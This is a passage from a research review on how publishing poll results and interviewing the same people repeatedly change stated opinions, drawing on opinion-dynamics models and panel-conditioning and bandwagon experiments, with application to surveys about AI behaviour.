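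Publishing the median would often have much the same effect as publishing the largest camp's position. In the 70–30 example, the median is 20. The majority already holds that position and the minority ignores it, so publishing it changes no opinions.

Formats that depend on which camp is larger also magnify small differences in camp size. Suppose 51 per cent of people hold position 35 and 49 per cent hold position 65. If the pollster publishes the position of the larger camp, the smaller camp moves towards it, and everyone settles at about 46. If the shares are reversed, everyone settles at about 54. With a published mean, the two outcomes would be 49.7 and 50.3. In about one wave out of four, a random sample of 1,000 would contain more people from the smaller camp, so the pollster would publish the wrong position.

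*Reducing complexity of multiagent systems with symmetry breaking* examines a similar format, in which polls report how far one side of a yes-or-no vote is ahead. It deliberately omits the confidence bound, on the grounds that people can't fully choose what they come across in newspapers and online comments. Anyone can influence anyone else, although people with more extreme views change them less readily. After each poll, voters feel a pull towards the leading side for a limited time. In the simulations, this pull grows with the square root of the lead, so a four-point lead pulls only twice as hard as a one-point lead.

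These simulations start with opinions balanced between yes and no, and every poll interviews the entire population, so there is no sampling error. Small chance differences in people's opinions still put one side ahead in the poll, and publishing the result pushes the population further toward that side. When the simulated voters started at random positions instead of evenly spaced ones, the range of possible final results almost doubled. The model supports the point that published polls magnify small differences, but it can't show when camps merge, because no voter in it holds an opinion too distant to be influenced.

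### Fixed messages and summaries that follow opinion

Researchers have studied broadcasts under bounded confidence for longer than they have studied polls. In *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, Pineda and Buendía (2014) added a mass-media message to both standard models. The message is always at one end of the scale, and it influences people only if it lies within their own confidence bound. At each step, a randomly chosen person considers the message with probability m and otherwise talks to others. They counted how often more than half of the 1,000 people came to agree with the message.

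If people hear nothing but the message, it wins exactly those who start within range. With opinions spread evenly and ε = 30, that is 30 per cent of people. Conversation can win more, because people who have moved towards the message bring others with them. But a message that people encounter too often can win fewer followers. When confidence bounds were fairly wide, raising m from 0.1 to 0.6 made the message less likely to win a majority. People near the message joined it so quickly that they moved out of everyone else's range before they could influence them. In the Hegselmann-Krause version, the message rarely won a majority at m = 0.6.

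The message did best when people differed moderately in how open they were. Such mixtures can also produce agreement without any broadcast. Lorenz describes a population in which some people have a bound of 11 and others a bound of 22. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, either bound alone is too narrow for consensus, but the mixed population can reach it because the more open people move between groups and draw the less open ones along. The final agreement may be far from the original average. The average poll range could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of publishing results, and pollsters would need to know how much the range varies.

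A fixed message only partly represents a poll, because a poll's result changes with the opinions of the people who react to it. In the 70–30 example, this feedback stops the drift. If the pollster had kept publishing 38, the majority would have approached 38 and stayed there, and the minority would never have come within range of that figure.

Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, studied two fixed media sources equally far from the centre on opposite sides. Conversation follows the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, but the media can reach everybody, and people are more likely to attend to the source nearer to their own view. If both sources lie within 20 points of the centre of a 100-point scale, a population that has gathered in the middle stays there. If they are further out, the middle is unstable, because a small chance movement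 to one side makes people attend more to the source on that side, which moves them further. With sources at 17.5 and 82.5, the main group in Zheng and Porter's equation stops near either 21 or 79.

Publishing the positions of two opposing camps could have a similar effect if readers mostly notice the camp closer to their own view, so even a balanced report might not produce a balanced response. The comparison is loose because real camps would shift as their members changed their views, whereas Zheng and Porter's sources stay fixed.

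The model in *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) is closer to a repeated poll. People see a summary of the population's current opinions and react to it, and the next summary reflects their reactions. The summary might come from an AI system that condenses an online discussion. Whether people meet an opinion directly or in the summary, they move towards it if it is close to their own, ignore it if it is further away, and move away from it if it is very distant.

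In Araújo's main example, converted to a scale of 100, two equal blocs stand at 25 and 75. People move towards opinions less than 30 points away and move away from those at least 45 points away, with 0.4 times the strength. The blocs are 50 points apart, so direct contact drives them further apart. A summary that reports only the mean, 50, is 25 points from each bloc and attracts both. Let λ be the share of influence that comes from the summary, with the rest coming from direct contact. Each bloc's distance from the centre then grows at the rate

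0.4(1−λ) − λ,

which is zero when λ = 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Below that share the blocs end up at the extremes, and above it they reach consensus.

The mean has this effect because it hides how far apart the blocs are. If the summary showed both blocs in their true positions, the same equation would give a growth rate of 0.4 for any λ. Each bloc would see the other as far enough away to be repelled by it, just as in direct contact. Publishing the full distribution, which many people would consider more honest, would then do nothing to stop the blocs from moving apart.

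Araújo also examines summaries that exaggerate the majority or present unequal sides as equal. As long as everyone finds the summary close enough to their own opinion to be drawn towards it, such an error shifts the mean but doesn't affect how fast disagreement grows or shrinks. Whether people share the same error also matters for survey design, because an error in a summary that everyone reads moves the whole population, while independent errors in individual summaries largely cancel out.

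Araújo describes the model as stylised and has not fitted it to data on how people respond. The result for the full distribution depends entirely on the assumption that people move away from distant opinions.

### Networks, noise and repulsion

On a social network, people can influence each other only if they know each other and hold similar opinions. In simulations that Lorenz reviews, the Hegselmann-Krause threshold for consensus is roughly 20 on a scale of 100 if the number of contacts per person grows with the population, and 50 if it doesn't. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) finds that widening the confidence bound, which makes people open to more distant opinions, can make consensus harder to reach. Koglin and colleagues add that on some networks opinions can keep oscillating and never settle completely.

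A poll partly makes up for missing contacts, because it reaches people who don't know each other. In the example with equal camps, suppose nobody at 20 has contact with anybody at 80. The first nine waves are the same as before. After that, the camps can't merge through conversation, but both keep moving towards the published 50, and after 20 waves they are only about seven points apart.

Conversation can also make opinions more extreme, not just average them. *A dynamical model of opinion formation in voting processes under bounded confidence* (Pilyugin and Campi, 2018) models voters who hear only people with similar views. These voters become more convinced, and almost every starting position leads to two camps at the extremes. Changing how much voters interact can reverse which option wins. The model contains no poll, but if real voters behaved this way, a poll result that told them only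 about their own side would probably reinforce this polarization.

Small random errors matter more with cut-offs than in the linear models. In the 70–30 population with ε_p = 17, the true mean of 38 is 18 points from the majority, so an exact poll would have no effect. A random sample of 1,000 typically misses the mean by about 0.9 points, and in roughly one wave in eight it gives 37 or less, so the majority notices the result and moves up. The majority is then closer to the true mean and more likely to notice the next result. After two such waves it responds about half the time, and after five nearly every time. The mean eventually climbs above 60, so a few errors of about a point or less set off a shift of more than 20 points.

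*A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities* (Kann and Feng, 2023) adds hostile ties to the Hegselmann-Krause model. Two people with such a tie push each other's opinions apart until they are outside each other's confidence bound. In simulations, this produced more separate groups than the standard model. With enough hostile ties, the final opinions also covered a much wider range than the initial ones, which is impossible in any averaging model.

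People might also react against the poll. Suppose that in the 70–30 example, with ε_p = 35 again, anyone at least 40 points from the published mean moves away from it by 4 per cent of the distance. The minority at 80 is 42 points away, so it moves up to 81.7, while the majority moves up to 21.8. Both groups keep moving up the scale, almost 60 points apart. After 12 waves the minority has almost reached 100, and the published mean has risen from 38 to 59.

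## Measuring the effect of being asked repeatedly

The models so far leave out panel conditioning. Researchers have measured it mostly in surveys about politics, social issues and health, so applying their results to surveys about AI behaviour requires a further inference.

### Why dropout can look like conditioning

The standard test compares returning respondents with a fresh sample in the same wave, but dropout alone can create a difference between the two groups. Suppose half of the developer's 1,000 recruits are interested in AI and give an average score of 70, while the other half are uninterested and average 50. If 450 of the interested recruits and 300 of the uninterested ones return for the second wave, the returning respondents will average 62 and a fresh sample will average 60, even though nobody has changed their mind.

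Comparing members of one panel with one another has the same problem. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which covers a panel of Austrian voters, had no independent fresh samples, so it tested whether people who had completed more waves gave more extreme answers or more "don't know" answers. But someone who completes 23 waves probably differed from other voters before the first one.

One correction, called survival matching, keeps only the fresh respondents who return for a later wave. In the example, they would also average 62, and the gap would disappear. Another correction uses the first wave, when nobody had been interviewed before. Respondents who stayed for later waves already averaged 62 in that first wave, compared with 60 for everyone, so the researcher subtracts two points.

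Both corrections assume that dropout follows a regular pattern. When Okubo simulated panels in which people's decision to return depended instead on how they happened to answer that day, both corrections gave estimates about 0.1 too high on the simulation's scale. Weighting the stayers by their background characteristics, which Okubo expects most researchers to try first, did worse. Its estimates were off by 0.11 to 0.31 whenever dropout depended on a trait the survey had not recorded.

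A gap that remains after correction still doesn't show which group gives the better answers. Okubo cites a study by Krueger, Mas and Niu, who found that the measured US unemployment rate varies with how many times people have been interviewed and concluded that it is unclear which group's answers are closest to the truth.

### Reflection and improvised answers

In 2009 Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith proposed the cognitive stimulus hypothesis, that survey questions prompt people to reflect. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024) suggest in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* that after an interview, people may think the issue over, discuss it with friends and family or follow the news more closely. By the next wave, their answers should be more consistent over time and across related questions, and fewer people should say "don't know". The hypothesis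 doesn't predict whether the average answer will move, or in which direction.

Sturgis and colleagues tested this hypothesis on the British Household Panel Survey and found support for it. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* that this evidence was observational and can't establish cause. The question is still open, and *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) starts from the same hypothesis and examines whether attitude changes in panels are real or result from repeated interviewing.

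Reflection can change people's answers most if they improvised their first ones. Schwarz and Bohner (2001) note that small changes in the wording, format or order of questions can strongly influence the attitudes people report, and that researchers disagree over whether this is measurement error or a sign that people improvise their answers.

If people improvised less, their answers would be more reliable, but the average would not necessarily change. The developer's standard deviation of 25 is a variance of 625. Suppose 400 of this comes from lasting differences between people and 225 from improvisation that varies at random from one interview to the next. Answers from two waves then correlate at 400/625, or 0.64. If reflection halves the variance from improvisation, the correlation between later waves rises to 0.78 and the standard deviation falls to 22.6, but the average remains 60, so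 a developer who published only averages would miss the change.

Reflection might also increase the spread of answers. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes it more extreme, partly because Tesser had found in earlier experiments that prolonged thought about a subject polarises attitudes to it. If half the respondents moved from 40 to 30 and the other half from 60 to 70, the average would stay at 50 while the standard deviation doubled.

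Kiley and Vaisey tested how often people's opinions change for good, using three-wave panels from the American General Social Survey. If someone answers 40 in the first wave and 60 in the second because they have changed their mind, the best guess for the third wave is near 60. If they have a settled view and their answers scatter around it, both earlier answers are equally informative and the best guess is near 50. According to the summary in Vaisey and Kiley (2021), about 40 per cent of the 183 variables showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the rest showed only weak evidence.

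That counts against the idea that a first interview leaves many people with new convictions. If it did, the second answer would have predicted the third much better than the first did. But the test can miss a shift that is the same for everyone. It also covers long-debated subjects, on which most adults have had years to form a view.

### Differences in the General Social Survey

The same survey provides some of the clearest evidence that interviews change answers. Warren and Halpern-Manners looked for conditioning in the survey in their 2012 article, but they examined only a narrow set of questions and did not rule out dropout as an explanation. In the later dissertation, Halpern-Manners examined 297 questions and used survival matching, comparing 1,536 people who answered for the second time in 2008 with 1,581 people who answered for the first time that year and came back in 2010.

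With 297 tests, chance alone should produce about 15 differences at the 5 per cent significance level and three at the 1 per cent level. Halpern-Manners found 35 and 21, respectively. After a correction that allows about a tenth of the reported differences to be false, 18 remained significant.

Some of these concerned values. Among returning respondents, 67.1 per cent said that people have a right to make hateful speeches in public, compared with 60.8 per cent of first-time respondents. Returning respondents were also more likely to call premarital sex always or almost always wrong (34.9 per cent compared with 30.8 per cent). Together with the ten-point difference on public assistance for Black Americans, these results show that conditioning can affect the distribution of stated opinions as well as their reliability. The average answer on assistance may not have changed, however. More people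 chose "about right", and if they came equally from "too little" and "too much", only the spread shrank.

One of the 18 differences raises a doubt about the comparison. Among returning respondents, 25.9 per cent were divorced or widowed, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. Being interviewed is unlikely to cause divorce or widowhood, so either returning respondents had become more willing to report their status or the two groups differed from the start. Halpern-Manners tested whether the people who dropped out of the two groups differed in age, income, party or other characteristics, and found no significant differences.

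Okubo addresses this kind of doubt by comparing returning and newer respondents on facts that interviews cannot change. In a Japanese panel, two groups recruited four years apart differed by only about 0.035 standard deviations across 23 questions about childhood circumstances, a difference that chance could explain. This suggests that dropout has not greatly changed the groups' make-up, but people with similar childhoods can still differ in their opinions.

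The General Social Survey interviews people two years apart, but repeated questioning may have a larger effect when the gap is shorter. Halpern-Manners randomly varied which questions members of an internet panel received, then questioned them again after a month or a year. Earlier questions about drunk driving and minor theft made people more likely to report such behaviour, though Cornesse and colleagues note that this effect appeared only after a month, not after a year. They also cite an experiment by Torche and colleagues in which earlier questions about drug and alcohol use made people less likely to report it, even a year later. Researchers therefore can't assume that conditioning always makes respondents more candid, or that it fades within a year.

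### Large panels that found little

Pew Research Center ran an experiment in its American Trends Panel, whose members take about two surveys a month. In November 2019 all members answered questions about news and media. Pew then randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive no more questions on the subject for most of the following year, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August 2020 both groups and newly recruited members answered some of the original questions.

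Pew found no evidence of harmful conditioning in party identification or in the behaviour it examined, such as following the news and discussing politics. A separate comparison of older and newer recruits found that people became slightly more likely to register to vote soon after joining. In three of six analyses, existing members reported following the news and discussing politics less than newcomers did, which Pew interprets as members answering more honestly.

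This is good evidence about news habits and party identification but weaker evidence about values. Pew gives belief in God as an example of a subject that surveys are unlikely to change, because people's views on it are well entrenched. The randomized part of the experiment also tests only the effect of more questions, since everyone in it had already answered at least once. To find the effect of a first survey, Pew had to compare members with new recruits and use weights to correct for dropout. Those weights work only if they capture the reasons people leave.

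The study by Binswanger and colleagues is closer to the case of unfamiliar value questions. They found that experienced respondents said "don't know" less often without stating systematically different preferences, but the comparison was not randomised.

Cornesse and colleagues ran a randomised test that covered many more questions than Pew's. They used the German Internet Panel, which surveys its members every other month. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, they invited 5,598 members to extra weekly surveys for 16 weeks and left 799 on the usual schedule. They compared the two groups' answers to 86 questions in the regular surveys over a year and a half, making 112 tests.

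Before correction, 21 tests showed a significant difference, while chance would produce about six. Significant differences were more common on questions that mentioned COVID-19 (8 of 22) than on questions about subjects unrelated to the weekly surveys (7 of 61). After a strict correction for the number of tests, five differences remained significant. The last column below converts these five to a 100-point scale.

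| Question | Original scale | Difference due to weekly surveys | On a scale of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling personally threatened by COVID-19 | 11-point | −0.81 | −8 |
| Perceived likelihood of infection | 7-point | −0.31 | −5 |
| General concern about COVID-19 | 4-point | +0.22 | +7 |
| Support for giving the federal states more powers in a pandemic | 11-point | +0.47 | +5 |
| Feeling depressed | 4-point | −0.18 | −6 |

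Cornesse and colleagues conclude that conditioning was only a minor issue. It was rare, but where it occurred, averages moved by five to eight points, more than the four-point rise in the developer's survey. Four of the five affected questions were about the subject of the weekly surveys. The answers also moved in different directions, as participants grew more concerned about the pandemic in general but felt less threatened themselves.

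The experiment could also have missed smaller effects. With groups of this size, a standard deviation of 25 and everyone answering, a difference would have to be about three points to pass the strict correction. The main analysis compared people who had joined at least one weekly survey with the whole control group, which included people who would have ignored the invitations. This weakens the protection that randomisation gives, although the two groups had similar demographic characteristics.

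The effects didn't clearly fade. One question asked people to weigh the economic damage of pandemic measures against their benefits to society. In the uncorrected tests, the groups' answers differed by about the same amount in all three waves that included the question, the last of which came a year after the weekly surveys ended.

### Four years of the same questions in Australia

Pennay and colleagues tested the reflection hypothesis directly. They followed 1,333 members of Life in Australia, an online panel that recruits by random sampling. These members answered a survey on social cohesion every July from 2018 to 2021. The survey's topics included people's sense of belonging, economic fairness and the acceptance of immigrants and minorities.

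If people had thought their views through, their answers to related questions should have increasingly reflected the same underlying attitude. Pennay and colleagues checked this for five pairs of questions. The connection became significantly stronger for social justice and acceptance of minorities, but weaker for people's sense of worth, and did not change significantly for belonging or political participation.

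Answers to individual questions did not become clearly more consistent either. The correlation between one year's answers and the next year's rose over time for 15 of 28 questions and fell for 13. Only two of the rises and three of the falls were statistically significant.

Greater consistency would not have proved that respondents had reflected on their answers. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) point out that people may repeat an answer because they remember it or because their opinion has not changed. On average, the Australian respondents gave the same answer in all four years to 10.7 of the 28 questions. Ninety-two per cent of them chose the second response option, usually "agree", every year on at least one question. Pennay and colleagues think it likely that some were agreeing to save effort.

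The average did move on 13 questions about immigration, inequality and discrimination, which the researchers had picked because people might change their answers to look good. It rose from 3.28 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 4.76, towards the more socially approved answers. That is about three points on a scale of 100, and most of the rise came in the last year. Counting only answers that crossed from one side of a question to the other, 42.5 per cent of people moved on balance towards the approved side and 22.5 per cent moved away from it.

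The researchers had expected the opposite, because people who come to trust a survey should find it easier to admit unpopular views. They suggest that panel members may come to feel they belong and start to care how they appear to the organisers. Payments, thank-you messages and newsletters could encourage this. Some panels also share results with their members, which could mix a publication effect with the conditioning.

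But the study had no fresh comparison group, so the three points may reflect a real change in Australian opinion over a period that included the pandemic. It could also have missed an early effect of joining the panel, because the July 2018 survey was the panel's 18th wave and 94 per cent of the people studied had belonged from the beginning.

Conservative voters moved towards the approved side on 1.65 questions on average, and progressive voters on 0.91. People who start with more unpopular answers have more room to move, and random variation between waves will bring some of them back towards the middle. The difference therefore doesn't show that interviews influence conservatives more.

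A German study had a similar result to the Australian one. *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, by Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, compared people with different amounts of experience in the GESIS Panel, which surveys its members every three months. According to Pennay and colleagues, respondents who had seen 23 sensitive questions a year earlier were more likely to skip them than respondents who were seeing them for the first time. In the General Social Survey, by contrast, returning respondents were 4.3 to 6.1 per cent less likely to refuse to report their income. Binswanger and colleagues found that "don't know" answers declined with experience, but the GESIS comparison found no such decline.

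### Interviews conducted by an AI system

An AI interviewer can ask people for their reasons, give them a counterexample and ask whether they still agree. If questions change opinions by prompting reflection, such an interview should change them more than a fixed questionnaire, which people can answer without much thought. This prediction has some indirect support from interviews conducted by people.

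Cornesse and colleagues suggest that their weekly surveys might have had a larger effect if interviewers had conducted them, because discussing a subject aloud could keep it in people's minds. For the yearly interviews about AI in *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation*, the researchers used the same guide each time, did not show it to participants beforehand and stayed neutral. They believed this reduced the risk of conditioning but did not eliminate it.

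An interviewer's presence can also affect answers immediately. Pennay and colleagues compared telephone interviews with the mostly self-completed online survey and found that people gave more socially approved answers by telephone to all 13 sensitive questions. It is unclear whether people try to make a good impression on an AI interviewer in the same way. If they do, switching from a questionnaire to an AI interviewer between waves could shift the average answer before respondents have done any reflection.

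To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to an AI interview or to the same opening questions without follow-ups, then give both groups the same questionnaire some months later. A difference in the groups' average answers would show that the follow-ups had a lasting effect on stated opinions. If the groups differed only in how consistent their answers were, that would suggest the conversation had made people's answers firmer without moving them in one direction.

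### What this implies for questions about AI behaviour

The measured effects come from surveys on other subjects, so what follows is inference. People probably improvise more when first asked what a chatbot should say about assisted dying than when asked about abortion or crime, so being interviewed again could change their answers more.

The average will move if improvised answers lean one way. Suppose a fifth of the developer's respondents have no settled view, and they average 80 at first because of the word "helpful" in the question, but 55 after thinking about it. If everyone else repeats their first answer, the overall average falls by five points. The findings of Binswanger and colleagues are the main reason to doubt that such shifts are common.

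The reassuring results from general-purpose panels may not carry over to a survey devoted to AI. Pew's members answer questions on many subjects, and in the German experiment the lasting differences were mostly on the subject that the additional surveys repeatedly covered. A survey that asks the same people about AI in every wave is more like those additional surveys than like a general-purpose panel.

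The German experiment measured the effect of adding weekly surveys to a schedule of one every other month. Both groups were already on that schedule, and even the newest members had received ten invitations before the experiment began. Any effect of the regular surveys would have been present in both groups and cancelled out of the comparison, so the experiment does not show that asking people every other month is harmless.

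## Measuring the effect of seeing other people's answers

To isolate the publication effect, researchers give people different information about what others think, then compare their answers. Because people are assigned to groups at random, any difference between the groups comes from either the information or sampling error. These experiments cover policy issues, online comments and factual guesses, so applying their results to surveys about AI behaviour is again an inference.

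### Published polls on policy questions

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans from an opt-in online sample how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum, on a scale from 0 to 100. The policies were reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements and public financing of elections. After some unrelated questions, the researchers showed respondents a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy. They had drawn the figure at random from 13 values between 20 and 80, but presented it as an average of the best available polls. Respondents then answered the same question again, and at the end they learned the true figures.

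Raising the reported support from 20 to 80 per cent increased respondents' own support by 8.1 points on average. Dividing this by the 60-point difference gives 0.14 as an estimate of the poll weight β, which is rough because respondents saw a percentage of supporters but answered with a probability. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Issue or group | Rise in own support when reported support goes from 20 to 80 per cent | Poll weight β | 95 per cent interval for β |
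|---|---|---|---|
| All three issues | 8.1 points | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Free trade | 13.5 points | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Troops in Afghanistan | 6.3 points | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.24 |
| Public financing of elections | 3.5 points | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| People whose first answer was 50 | 18.8 points | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.45 |

The intervals are so wide that chance could explain why free trade shows the largest effect. There is stronger evidence that settled opinions move less. The effect shrank by 0.38 points for every point between a person's first answer and 50, which leaves almost no effect on people who started at 0 or 100. Free trade fits this pattern, because 20 per cent of respondents began within a point of 50 on that issue, compared with 14 and 15 per cent on the other two. If few people have settled views on what a chatbot should say, seeing published results could change their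 answers on that topic more than it changes answers on long-debated policies.

Other experiments also find movement towards the majority. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active organisations. When they could see polls, the most popular option gained 7 per cent more votes on average, drawn from both unpopular and moderately popular options. In *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, Toff (2018) gives further evidence that media reports of majority support for a policy can reinforce that majority, though only under some conditions. In *The Power of Polls*, however, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) still considered the effect of polls on voting behaviour in elections uncertain.

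### A poll that feeds on its own results

The experiment most like a repeated public survey found no significant effect of seeing other people's answers. Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (*Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, 2017) asked 4,582 members of the Norwegian Citizen Panel, which recruits by random sampling, about admitting more Syrian refugees, mandatory measles vaccination, or both. They divided respondents into successive groups of 425. In each group, some people answered without seeing a chart, and the rest first saw a pie chart of how the previous group's chart-viewers had answered. The first chart used only 10 to 15 answers, so that it was likely to be wrong.

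On refugees, the first chart showed 40 per cent in favour of admitting more. Among the people who saw it, 52 per cent were in favour, and among those who saw that result, 61 per cent were. At each stage, the answers of people who saw no chart did not differ significantly from the answers of those who saw one. Without these control groups, the rise would have looked like a bandwagon effect.

This result is compatible with a β of 0.14. The first chart showed answers about 12 points below the next group's, so the expected shift is less than two points. If each group split evenly and answers had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, a single comparison would have needed a difference of about six points to reach significance. On vaccination, answers could not rise much because the control group already averaged 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7.

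A β of 0.14 would not have produced a feedback loop in this design either. Each group consisted of new people, and about 14 per cent of the first chart's error would have carried over to the next group and 2 per cent to the one after. The experiment is therefore evidence against runaway cascades among people who see one result. It does not show whether opinions drift slowly when the same people see a new result at every wave.

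The charts changed the spread of the answers. On both issues, 25 to 29 per cent fewer people chose "neither agree nor disagree" after seeing a chart. In the linear models, publishing the average moves people's answers closer together, but here seeing the distribution seems to have pushed undecided people to take a side.

### Why people move towards a majority or away from it

Rothschild and Malhotra list several reasons people may join a majority. They may want others to accept them, or want to be on the winning side. They may treat a popular view as evidence that it is right. They may also support the side they expect to win to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with the outcome.

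A developer should read a shift differently depending on the motive, because someone who learns from others has changed their mind, while someone who wants acceptance may only have changed their answer. In *Rationalizing systematic discrepancies between election outcomes and opinion polls*, Gamberi, Vivo and colleagues (2022) model voters who have a private preference and a public one, either or both of which can be influenced by other people's declared views. An experiment that repeats a question straight after showing a poll records only the public preference. The vote over $1,200 is somewhat better evidence of a real change, because participants were deciding where money would go.

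Some people move away from the majority view, out of sympathy for the losing side (the underdog effect) or resentment at being pressured (reactance). *Social Influence on Policy Preference* (2018) illustrates reactance with a study in which raising the legal drinking age from 19 to 21 increased drinking among underage American students. When answers are averaged, these shifts can cancel out shifts towards the majority.

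What people believed before they saw the figure also matters. Rothschild and Malhotra did not ask about this in the main experiment because the question might have weakened the effect. In a follow-up study, people's guesses about public support had a standard deviation of 19 points. The median guess was 71 per cent for withdrawing troops and 50 per cent for free trade. In the Norwegian vaccination experiment, people who saw the charts raised their estimates of public support. A statistical analysis linked this correction to a shift in their own views towards the majority, even though the charts' overall effect on views was not significant. This link is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because the analysis assumes that nothing else influenced both estimates and views.

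### Votes on comments and guesses about facts

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how seeing a running score affects people's ratings. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news-aggregation site similar to Reddit. Fake positive votes made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. The 32 per cent is a relative increase, so if 10 per cent of readers would otherwise have voted for a comment, about 13 per cent would after a fake positive vote. Fake negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

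The positive half of this result supports Lee and Kim's model, in which early votes have a lasting influence on a live tally, but the negative half does not, because planted votes in their model work equally well for either side. A developer who showed respondents a running score therefore could not assume that errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

The size of the effect varies considerably, even among similar tasks. Grabowicz's *Bayesian Social Influence in the Online Realm* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 participants rated online videos while the researchers controlled the comments and ratings underneath. Between 5 and 40 per cent of participants adopted the majority opinion in the comments.

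Experiments with factual questions allow closer control. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to guess quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. The students worked in groups of 12, guessed five times per question and earned money for accuracy. Between guesses they saw the group's average, everyone's guesses, or nothing.

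Both kinds of feedback strongly reduced the spread of the guesses without significantly improving the group's accuracy. Students also became more confident as their guesses converged. Answering the same question five times without feedback had almost no effect, so nearly all the convergence came from seeing the results rather than from being asked repeatedly.

The average can be misleading. When students guessed Switzerland's population density, which is 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, their median first guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean up to 2,644. Students who saw a mean of this kind were adjusting to a figure far above what most of them believed. On a scale from 0 to 100, no single answer can distort the mean that much, though few people's answers may be close to it.

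Guesses about facts and votes on comments are not values. Lorenz and colleagues paid students to get close to the truth, so the students had good reason to use other people's guesses. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that findings conflict on whether social influence helps or harms a group's accuracy. On questions of value, people have less reason to follow others for the sake of accuracy, but they still have social reasons to do so.

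Of these experiments, the ones on refugees and compulsory vaccination come closest to moral judgements, and neither found a significant shift in the average. Farjam and Loxbo (2024), in *Social conformity or attitude persistence*, studied disputes central to America's culture war, where they expect people to hold on to their attitudes. This expectation fits Rothschild and Malhotra's finding that people with strong views barely reacted. But people's views on how a chatbot should handle such disputes may be much less settled.

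### How far people move when others are far away

The shift towards another person's opinion could keep growing with its distance from the respondent's own, as in the linear models, or stop beyond a cut-off, as in bounded-confidence models. It could also weaken gradually or turn into repulsion, where the respondent moves away from the other opinion.

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, compared these possibilities in two experiments at the University of Groningen. In Study 1, students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one anonymous person's opinion on one of the issues and rated their own again, repeating this seven to nine times with new people and issues. The data covered 617 exchanges among 89 students. For each additional point between the two opinions, students moved on average roughly a third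 of a point further towards the other person. They showed neither a cut-off nor repulsion.

In Study 2, researchers paired 100 students in the laboratory and tried to make them dislike some of their partners. A student might learn, for example, that a partner had betrayed them in a game or sent them a stigmatising message. In the ordinary rounds, 35 per cent of opinions moved towards the partner's after the students first saw it, 58 per cent did not change and 7 per cent moved away. When the researchers encouraged dislike, the figures were 33, 58 and 9 per cent. But students gave these partners an average rating of 57 on a scale from 0 (very much disliking) to 100, compared with 60 in the ordinary rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to someone they really dislike.

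Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, found a different pattern with written arguments. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit Dutch people interested in politics, 199 in the first study, and showed them short arguments about development aid and tax deals with multinationals. In the fitted model, readers moved about a fifth of the way toward an argument that was close to their own opinion. This share declined steadily as the distance grew and reached zero at about 80 points, beyond which readers moved away from the argument.

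The table gives the average shift that each fitted curve implies, in points towards the opinion shown.

| Distance from own opinion | Takács and colleagues, Study 1 | Takács and colleagues, Study 2 (ordinary rounds) | Keijzer and colleagues, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 80 | 17.1 | 15.7 | 0.1 |

The curves agree fairly well at 25 points and completely disagree at 80. One reason may be that people react differently to a number than to an argument. Another is that someone who is 80 points away from another person must be within 20 points of one end of the scale. If they answer a little differently the second time, for whatever reason, they will usually move inwards and thus towards the other person. Both Groningen studies showed everyone another opinion, so they could not subtract this random movement, and their curves probably overstate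 influence at large distances. Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment avoids this problem because the figure people saw was unrelated to their first answer.

Random changes in people's answers can be as large as the effect being measured. In a second study, Keijzer and colleagues showed some respondents arguments written by earlier participants and had others answer twice without reading any. The two groups' answers changed by indistinguishable amounts.

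Evidence that people move away from other people's answers is weak. Keijzer and colleagues found negative shifts beyond 80 points, but do not consider them strong enough to reject the assumption of no repulsion. Political messages in everyday settings may work differently. Starnini and colleagues describe a field experiment on Twitter in which conservatives' positions became more extreme after bots reshared posts from the other political side. People who see a stream of partisan posts also learn who is speaking and what they are arguing, which they cannot learn from a published average.

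Research on factual estimates finds the opposite of bounded confidence. According to *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, people give more weight to the group's average the further it is from their own guess. This means they move a larger share of the distance towards it, perhaps because a large gap suggests that their own guess is wrong. *Crowd control* reports the same pattern but cites two studies in which the weight fell at large distances.

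Other experiments in Starnini and colleagues' review also conflict. In Chacoma and Zanette's experiment, people most often kept their opinion, and whether they changed it depended on differences in confidence, not differences in opinion. In Balietti and colleagues' survey experiment on wealth redistribution, people moved more towards a peer who seemed close to them, as bounded confidence would predict.

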